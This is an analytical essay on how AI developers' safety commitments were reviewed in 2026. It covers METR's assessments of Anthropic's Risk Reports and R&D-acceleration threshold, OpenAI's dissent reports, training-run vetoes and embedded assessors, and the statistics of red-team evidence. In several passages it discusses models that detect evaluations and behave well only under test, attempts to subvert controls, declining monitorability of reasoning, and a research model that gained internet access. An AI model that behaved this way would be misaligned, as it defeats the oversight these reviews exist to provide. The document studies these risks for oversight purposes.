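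Anthropic revised the report during the review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. The reviewers also checked the redactions and found them justified on balance. At their request, Anthropic summarised what it had blacked out about the differences between its models. These improvements depended on the developer's cooperation, and METR did not think its methods at that stage would withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

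In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and according to METR (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, one of METR's main worries was evaluation awareness.

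Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, explains that the support for this claim was thin. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

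The most reassuring answer the survey offered was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen such answers would fit any risk from zero to almost one half. Anthropic had also told respondents that the survey was a main input for ruling the danger in or out, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been forecasting a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, although it received only summaries of the conversations. But questioning only the alarming answers can only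 make the result more reassuring, just as the team at the booking company could only gain by retrying failed tests.

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that the model had automated a key field of research. The evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so if Anthropic had needed to persuade METR before the release, the report's argument would probably have failed.

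The review did correct the record on the fifth employee. Anthropic was expected to revise its account, so METR published one review of the original report and another that allowed for the revision, letting readers see what had changed. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for "very unlikely". It also wanted earlier warning signs, such as how quickly training methods become more efficient. However, METR began the work on 6 March and published it on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover.

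Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the overall direction. The July wording of the threshold meets this objection by focusing on the rate of progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

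Constantin notes that Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

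METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

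METR was right about this. If the threshold requires a speed-up that more likely than not exceeds two, Anthropic's answer was defensible, and the company had a reason to think its estimate ran high. But someone reading the public sentence could have imagined a speed-up of 1.3, while Anthropic knew that the speed-up was too close to two for its measurement to show whether it had crossed the threshold. A report meant to give early warning should have included that uncertainty.

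The review in which METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold came out on 5 November. On the same day, METR published a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

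The part of the evidence that METR could publish came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. How fast the score has risen depends on how one analyses it:

| Reading of the evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
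| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | about 2 |
| Part of that doubling due to AI, if AI's share is 80 percent | about 1.8 |

The main analysis has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR thought most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny says the figure of 1.4 may be due to the index understating Anthropic's earlier models, or to Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

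The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress seems to have been slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, so the ratio under the policy could be lower than METR's. It could also be higher if AI was already helping a good deal by 2025, because METR's baseline would then be too fast.

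The 80 percent in the last row is METR's subjective guess at AI's share of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. A strict reading of the threshold could require AI alone to supply the full factor of two, and METR's guess implies that it supplies only about 1.8. Cotra asks only whether AI plausibly explains the doubling, and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

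This second condition is also easier to manipulate, because outsiders can't see why a company's progress sped up. When Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the earlier trend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive. The explanation may well have been true, but a company could give the same one after every jump, and only someone with access to its research could contradict it.

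Even the first condition is hard to check from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. In his view, adding the latest internal models rules out that reading. It also raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks). He also reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was hardly looking for a dramatic result.

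METR warned that the benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated. The last numeric threshold in Anthropic's policy therefore depends on tests that go out of date, much like the tests the company dropped.

### More access and more redactions

METR's team had unusually good access. Between 12 August and 29 October, it did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. In that time it held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. The team did not try out the unreleased models, and Brinsa reports that it never asked to.

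Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question. The reason may have been harmless, but a company with this power could drop a question to avoid an unfavorable finding and let the rest of the review continue.

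Anthropic's control over what METR published changed during 2026. Under a nondisclosure agreement for the May review, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. It did neither, and METR said it wanted to end the general veto. The veto still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review of that section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal Risk Report, and Anthropic again redacted nothing.

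METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced new terms in October giving independent evaluators access close to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms to govern later work. METR mentions no veto in the redaction statements on its two November publications. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it.

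Anthropic's formal power had apparently shrunk, but the company used much more of it, redacting more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely but had to ask readers to trust its judgement more than it would have liked.

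Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, made the same argument in public and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is serious, because publishing a description of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same and so worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and McCandlish is one of the two executives who approve the Risk Reports.

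In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to judge whether the redactions were fair. Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for them: the risk of misuse, and commercial sensitivity disproportionate to any public benefit. Those redactions were small, and METR could describe what they covered. In November, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access later. That risk makes even an honest reviewer a weak check on redactions.

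Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A milder remedy would be for the company to promise to publish redacted passages after a fixed delay, say a year. Details of training methods lose commercial value quickly in this industry, and reviewers would know that the public could eventually check their work.

### The declaration to investors

In late October Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Cotra noted that in the first week of November the company was telling investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, an amended prospectus stated that, based on what Anthropic expected from future models, it had met the threshold. It is impossible to tell from the dates whether METR's review prompted the change. US law makes companies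 liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, and this may also have encouraged candour.

The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The policy's extra duties apply to models that have crossed the threshold, and a declaration based on future models does not by itself establish whether Mythos 5.2 had done so. A company could use the word "expect" to give an early warning while postponing those duties.

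A reader might suspect from this sequence that Anthropic reworded the threshold to stay below it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the end of the period that the August report covered. Anthropic then assessed itself against the reworded threshold and placed itself just under it. Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate, instead of an average one, also makes the threshold harder to reach.

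An honest repair of a bad definition explains more of the evidence than an attempt to avoid crossing the threshold. METR had complained in May that Anthropic was asking about full automation when it should have worried about acceleration, and the July wording covers acceleration. The new wording counts expected as well as observed progress and requires only a plausible link to AI, and both changes make the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic also gave METR the private report, which contained the sentence that undercut the public report. If Anthropic did change the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, it gained about four months.

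The August summary deserves more suspicion than the rewording because it turned "just below two, and plausibly above" into "not yet" without any change of definition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic did leave out something important about automated research. METR's access brought it to light; otherwise the public would have had only the reassuring part until November.

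### What crossing the line required

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, because neither of its promises to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Crossing it can make outside review mandatory, and presumably would for a Risk Report with redactions as heavy as those in METR's assessment. Anthropic wrote in February that its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not automate research.

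These mild consequences probably made it easier to admit that the threshold had been crossed, as Karnofsky would expect. But they also meant that the same executives still decided what to do next, even after a correct warning. Brinsa notes that Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and had called on the industry to slow down. That call was a request to competitors and governments, not a requirement for Anthropic under the policy.

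Review delays also matter more as progress speeds up. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months. An evaluator inside the company could shorten the delay, but the policy would have to require executives to wait for the evaluator's opinion before deciding, which version 3.4 does not do.

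## OpenAI's dissent reports and individual vetoes over training runs

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make their decision before outside criticism arrives. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which criticism comes before the decision and any one of several leaders can block the decision. The guidelines also apply earlier than most safety rules, because they cover whether to start or continue training a model.

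The guidelines concern *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model learning to work as an agent practises with software tools, so it can do damage before anyone considers releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. A new training run can therefore amount to a graduation even though no customer is involved.

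### From safety case to veto

The procedure starts with structured safety documentation, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that it will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

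*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, a reporter at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the other steps. The safety case must cover how the team keeps training from rewarding bad behaviour, contains the model in an isolated computing environment, and monitors what the model does. The team must also track the model's awareness of being evaluated. The account gives no pass mark for any of these requirements.

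Another team member then looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The separate estimate is a good idea because a critic who only comments can list twenty small flaws without saying whether the run is dangerous, and the training team can fix the wording of all twenty. If the team puts the chance of a serious incident at one in a thousand and the dissenter puts it at one in twenty, rewording the safety case won't resolve the disagreement.

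Dissenters have a duty to object, and the training team has to reply. The file goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. Dissenters apparently have no power to stop the run themselves.

A training run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert by a set deadline. The company should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem such as a security hole undermines the safety case. Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, although an acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the alert. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. If the model has been grading other models or writing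 their training data, stopping its run does not undo the damage to them.

The vetoes depart from OpenAI's earlier practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversaw these decisions. But under the new guidelines, an objection from the head of safety would stop the run.

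### The pause and what is in force

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, so it can't count as an early success for them.

OpenAI had also paused training earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work whenever continuing posed an unacceptable risk, as it had done before.

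These pauses are evidence that a developer under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence about vetoes, because a veto matters when one leader wants to stop and the others want to carry on. The public accounts of the guidelines mention no case of anyone using a veto and no duty to announce one, so a leader could use one without the public finding out.

It is also unclear whether the vetoes bind anyone yet. According to IT之家, OpenAI said that the leaders "should" each have one, and that it had begun to put its recommendations into practice and expected to keep adjusting them. Safety cases seem to be further along. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced them, and an agreement it signed that month gives one outside assessor access to the documents. The dissent reports and vetoes are best treated as a procedure that OpenAI was still introducing in autumn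 2026.

The measures OpenAI announced on 18 November are more concrete. They divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and require a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Lehane wrote in September that one such check already applied to the company's Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

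The 35-second threshold is easy to check and won't go out of date as models improve, but it measures only how fast the company can stop a model after someone gives the order. The dissent report and the vetoes are supposed to ensure that someone gives that order.

### How vetoes add up

If any one of several leaders can veto a training run, an unsafe run is less likely to go ahead, but a safe one is more likely to be stopped. Suppose each leader, like the reviewer at the booking company, objects to half of the unsafe runs and a tenth of the safe ones. If three leaders judge independently, all three approve an unsafe run 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³) and a safe run 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

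| Who can stop the run | Unsafe run goes ahead | Safe run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One leader decides alone | 50% | 90% |
| Two of three leaders must object | 50% | 97% |
| Any one of three leaders can veto | 12.5% | 73% |
| Any one of three can veto, but all are under pressure not to | 51% | 88% |

Majority voting allows as many unsafe runs here as a single leader would, because each leader has only a 50% chance of spotting one. The veto cuts unsafe runs to a quarter of that number, but it also stops more than a quarter of the safe ones.

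Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of an unsafe run compares with the benefit of a safe one. If one run in ten is unsafe, replacing a single leader with three veto-holders is worthwhile as long as the harm is more than about four times the benefit. Each further veto achieves less, because it halves an already small number of unsafe runs while still blocking a tenth of the remaining safe ones. A fourth is worthwhile only if the harm is more than ten times the benefit, and a seventh only if it is about sixty times. A company that kept adding veto-holders to look careful would eventually block safe runs for almost no gain in safety.

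A needless veto may do less harm than these numbers suggest, because the team can improve the safety case and try again. But retries also give unsafe runs more chances to get through, as at the booking company. If the three leaders judge each new version afresh, a run whose flaw remains has a 33 percent chance of getting through in three attempts. They should therefore see the earlier vetoes and what has changed since.

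*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older essay, proposed that a risky deployment should need approval from four separate groups, and claimed that such a rule would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. To avoid needless stops, it sensibly suggested that people could disagree without automatically casting a veto, and that each group would have an emergency button to halt everything until there was time to think. A leader who was uneasy but unsure could then say so without blocking the deployment.

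### Objectors who share a boss

The 12.5 percent figure holds only if the leaders make mistakes independently of one another. If all three rely on the same flawed monitoring report, three vetoes may work no better than one.

Shared incentives do similar damage. The last row of the table assumes that pressure to keep training on schedule makes every leader suppress 60 percent of their objections, justified or not. Each leader then catches 20 percent of unsafe runs instead of 50, and 51 percent of unsafe runs go ahead. Three leaders under this pressure stop about as many unsafe runs as one leader without it.

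This is a serious worry at OpenAI because one of the vetoes belongs to the head of research or a vice president, and IT之家 also lists these people among those responsible for the training runs. The guidelines would make them answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and would count both in their performance reviews, which should make them prepare more carefully. But a leader whose own department wants the run is unlikely to block it at the last step, so it is safer to count only two independent vetoes, which let through 25 percent of unsafe runs. The chief scientist presumably wants the research to succeed as well.

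That leaves the head of safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. This is an ordinary way to run a department, but it means a specialist who sees a danger has one natural route to a veto, which is to persuade the head of safety.

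Dissenters are more exposed still, because they are junior to the leaders they have to convince. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an open letter to the company's oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired the week before. They write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a disputed affair, and the three say they acted within the company's norms. Whoever is right, the effect on dissent depends on what the remaining staff believe, because an employee who thinks the limits of acceptable conduct have moved without notice will write a milder report.

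Giving the dissenter a veto would help little if leaders act on the dissent report, but a lot if they don't. Suppose the dissenter finds the flaw in 60 percent of unsafe runs, and each of three independent leaders vetoes a run 80 percent of the time after reading about a real flaw. The report then cuts the share of unsafe runs that go ahead from 12.5 percent to about 5.5 percent. A veto for the dissenter would reduce it only to 5 percent, because the leaders already act on nearly everything the dissenter finds. But if the leaders are under pressure and each still objects to only 20 percent of unsafe runs after reading the report, the report changes nothing, and a veto for the dissenter would cut the share from 51 percent to about 20 percent.

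The dissenter needs a veto mainly in companies whose leaders don't listen, but those companies are also the most likely to choose a compliant dissenter. A less disruptive protection would be to draw dissenters by lot from people outside the training team's chain of command and send every report to the board committee unedited. 卜 reports that the guidelines already make the safety case available to internal oversight bodies such as that committee, and give auditors enough access to check it.

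OpenAI could also publish how many runs its leaders reviewed and how many they stopped. With the error rates assumed here, ten reviews in a row without a veto would happen only about 4 percent of the time, even if every run were safe. Such a record would suggest that the leaders make far fewer needless objections than assumed, settle objections privately before the formal review, or don't object at all.

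### Assessors inside the company

People who don't work for OpenAI have less to fear from objecting. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work within it: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like contract work than assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety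 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many records of earlier runs and the safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and it pays for their computing but not for their work.

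If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. This is better than having no way to appeal beyond the people being assessed. But everyone Transluce can appeal to is connected to OpenAI, and the rules don't provide for an outside arbitrator.

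The assessors' main protection is the right to disclose what OpenAI refused them. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

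The most damaging restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the committee will receive the complete findings. The guidelines exist because a model can be dangerous long before release, yet the public will learn only about released models from this assessment. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain redactions but do cover internal models.

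Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. By early December the two organisations were arguing about the study's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

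The public terms attach no consequence to a finding of "unable to determine." None of the assessors appears to have a veto over a training run, and an inconclusive assessment doesn't stop one. OpenAI could treat such a finding as a gap in the safety case, which the training team would have to fill before continuing the run. Refusing assessors access could then hold up the run as well as draw criticism in a report.

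### What 520 clean answers prove

One of the claims Apollo planned to assess is that strong evaluations and *red teaming* do not lead models to attempt subversion. A red team tries to make a model misbehave, and safety cases often cite a red team's failure to do so as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the red team was to find a problem if there was one.

In the simplest case, a tester gives a model 520 independent prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so a rate of 1 percent is hard to believe. The highest failure rate that would still produce no harmful answers 5 percent of the time is just under 0.6 percent. Statisticians call this rate the upper bound at 95 percent confidence, and dividing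 three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of it.

Whether a bound of 0.6 percent is reassuring depends on how serious the harm is. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 6,000 harmful answers. This hardly matters for a coding assistant that sometimes writes rude comments, but even one harmful answer could be too many for a model that might help someone make a weapon. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million prompts with no harmful answers.

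In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July, Kaur (2026) calculates how much red-team results should change anyone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and calculates how many times more likely a result is under one than under the other. A test of 520 prompts has a 0.5 percent chance of finding no failures if the failure rate is 1 percent, and a 7.4 percent chance if the rate is 0.5 percent. Finding no failures therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14.

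The paper also compares finding no harmful answers in 520 with finding one, and concludes that at a 1 percent rate the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results suggest that the rate is below 1 percent, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time should produce about five harmful answers in 520. The comparison therefore does not mean that 520 good answers outweigh one bad one. The factors below follow from Kaur's figures.

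| Failure rates compared | No failure in 520 favours | One failure in 520 favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | the lower rate, by 14 | the lower rate, by 6.8 |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | the lower rate, by 3.7 | the lower rate, by 1.8 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | the lower rate, by 1.3 | the higher rate, by 1.5 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | the lower rate, by 1.03 | the higher rate, by 1.9 |

(The 1.4 is the ratio of the logarithms of 14 and 6.8, since Kaur measures evidence in bits.)

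A clean record outweighs a single failure that counts against the model only when the rate is in the narrow range between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. Below that range the failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the failure no longer counts against the model in this comparison. Kaur also separates how often a model fails from whether it can fail. Testers can nearly prove that a model can fail by reproducing one harmful answer, but they can't rule it out with any number of clean prompts.

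For rare harms, a test with no failures is almost no evidence of safety, as the last row shows. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds of the worrying hypothesis if the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Existing tests are large enough for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. A leader who reads in a safety case that a model passed 520 prompts about a catastrophic failure should hardly change their mind about the risk.

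A better red team can provide more evidence than a larger set of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the result favours safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would when the rates compared are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. A campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of both kinds of model provides no evidence either way if it finds nothing. The usual statistic, the share of attacks that succeed, doesn't distinguish between these two campaigns.

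The same reasoning applies when a dissent report contains no serious concerns. If dissenters raise an alarm over 60 percent of unsafe runs and 20 percent of safe ones, their silence halves the odds that a run is unsafe. If they have learned to keep quiet and raise an alarm over 10 percent of each, their silence doesn't change the odds. OpenAI could measure this by occasionally giving a dissenter a safety case with a planted flaw and recording how often the dissenter notices it.

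### Tests that differ from real use

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and that the model treats them like real use. Kaur lists three conditions, which are that there are enough prompts, that the prompts are representative, and that good behaviour on the test reflects a general property of the model and not skill at passing this test.

Test prompts can easily fail to be independent. If the 520 prompts are 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the tester has only 52 independent observations. A model that fails on 1 percent of requests would then have a 59 percent chance of showing no failures, instead of 0.5 percent, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from just under 0.6 percent to 5.6 percent.

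Test prompts can also miss a whole kind of use. Suppose that 5 percent of an agent's real work consists of long tasks with access to other people's accounts, and that it misbehaves in a fifth of these and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 1 percent. If the test contains only short questions, the agent will pass all of them, whether there are 520 or 520,000. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to short questions, so the safety case has to include a separate argument that they resemble the agent's real work.

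Evaluation awareness is worse, because the model makes the test unrepresentative. Suppose a model would misbehave on 1 percent of prompts in real use, but detects nine tests out of ten and behaves well on those. Its failure rate under test falls to 0.1 percent, and its chance of showing no failures rises from 0.5 to 59 percent. If it detects every test, that chance is 100 percent, however many prompts the tester uses. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, further tests can't add much information.

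Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This is presumably why the guidelines require training teams to track that awareness. But a low measured rate of awareness has the same weakness as a clean result, since it includes only the cases that testers can recognise.

Apollo planned to supplement red teaming by examining whether training rewarded subversion, whether models had attempted it during real internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Finding no attempts in months of internal use means little if the monitors would have missed them. A clean red-team result is more convincing if investigators can read the model's reasoning and see that it did not suspect a test. If OpenAI limits the assessment to one part of one model's training, Apollo may not be able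 to check these findings against each other.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become harder. Korbak and colleagues write that the monitorability of frontier models is getting worse, and quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who calls it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They want developers to stop making changes that further reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. Pachocki's post is one of those that carry a veto under the guidelines, so he could refuse a training run for this reason.

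## Rules proposed for all developers and who must prove what

OpenAI wants every developer to stop at the same points, because competitors gain time if one of OpenAI's leaders vetoes a training run. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

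Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks the number OpenAI suggested misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

### A number that decides when proof is due

The number is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each *token* (a word or piece of a word), the model gives every possible next token a probability. The *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of two means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

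In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a huge body of text, so developers should track how well their models do this. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of 1.97 to 2.01, so a limit in that range would need very precise measurement.

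Once models' scores reached an agreed limit, developers would have to wait until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. An evidence procedure, not the score, would determine whether the developers' proof was sufficient. If the evidence was inconclusive, they would have to stay below the limit, so they would carry the burden of proof.

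Most of that procedure is still missing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, Downes, 2026). That is too harsh on the design, which would stop a developer that can't make its case, but he is right about the present because no limit has been set yet.

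### What perplexity misses

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The reinforcement learning that follows can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

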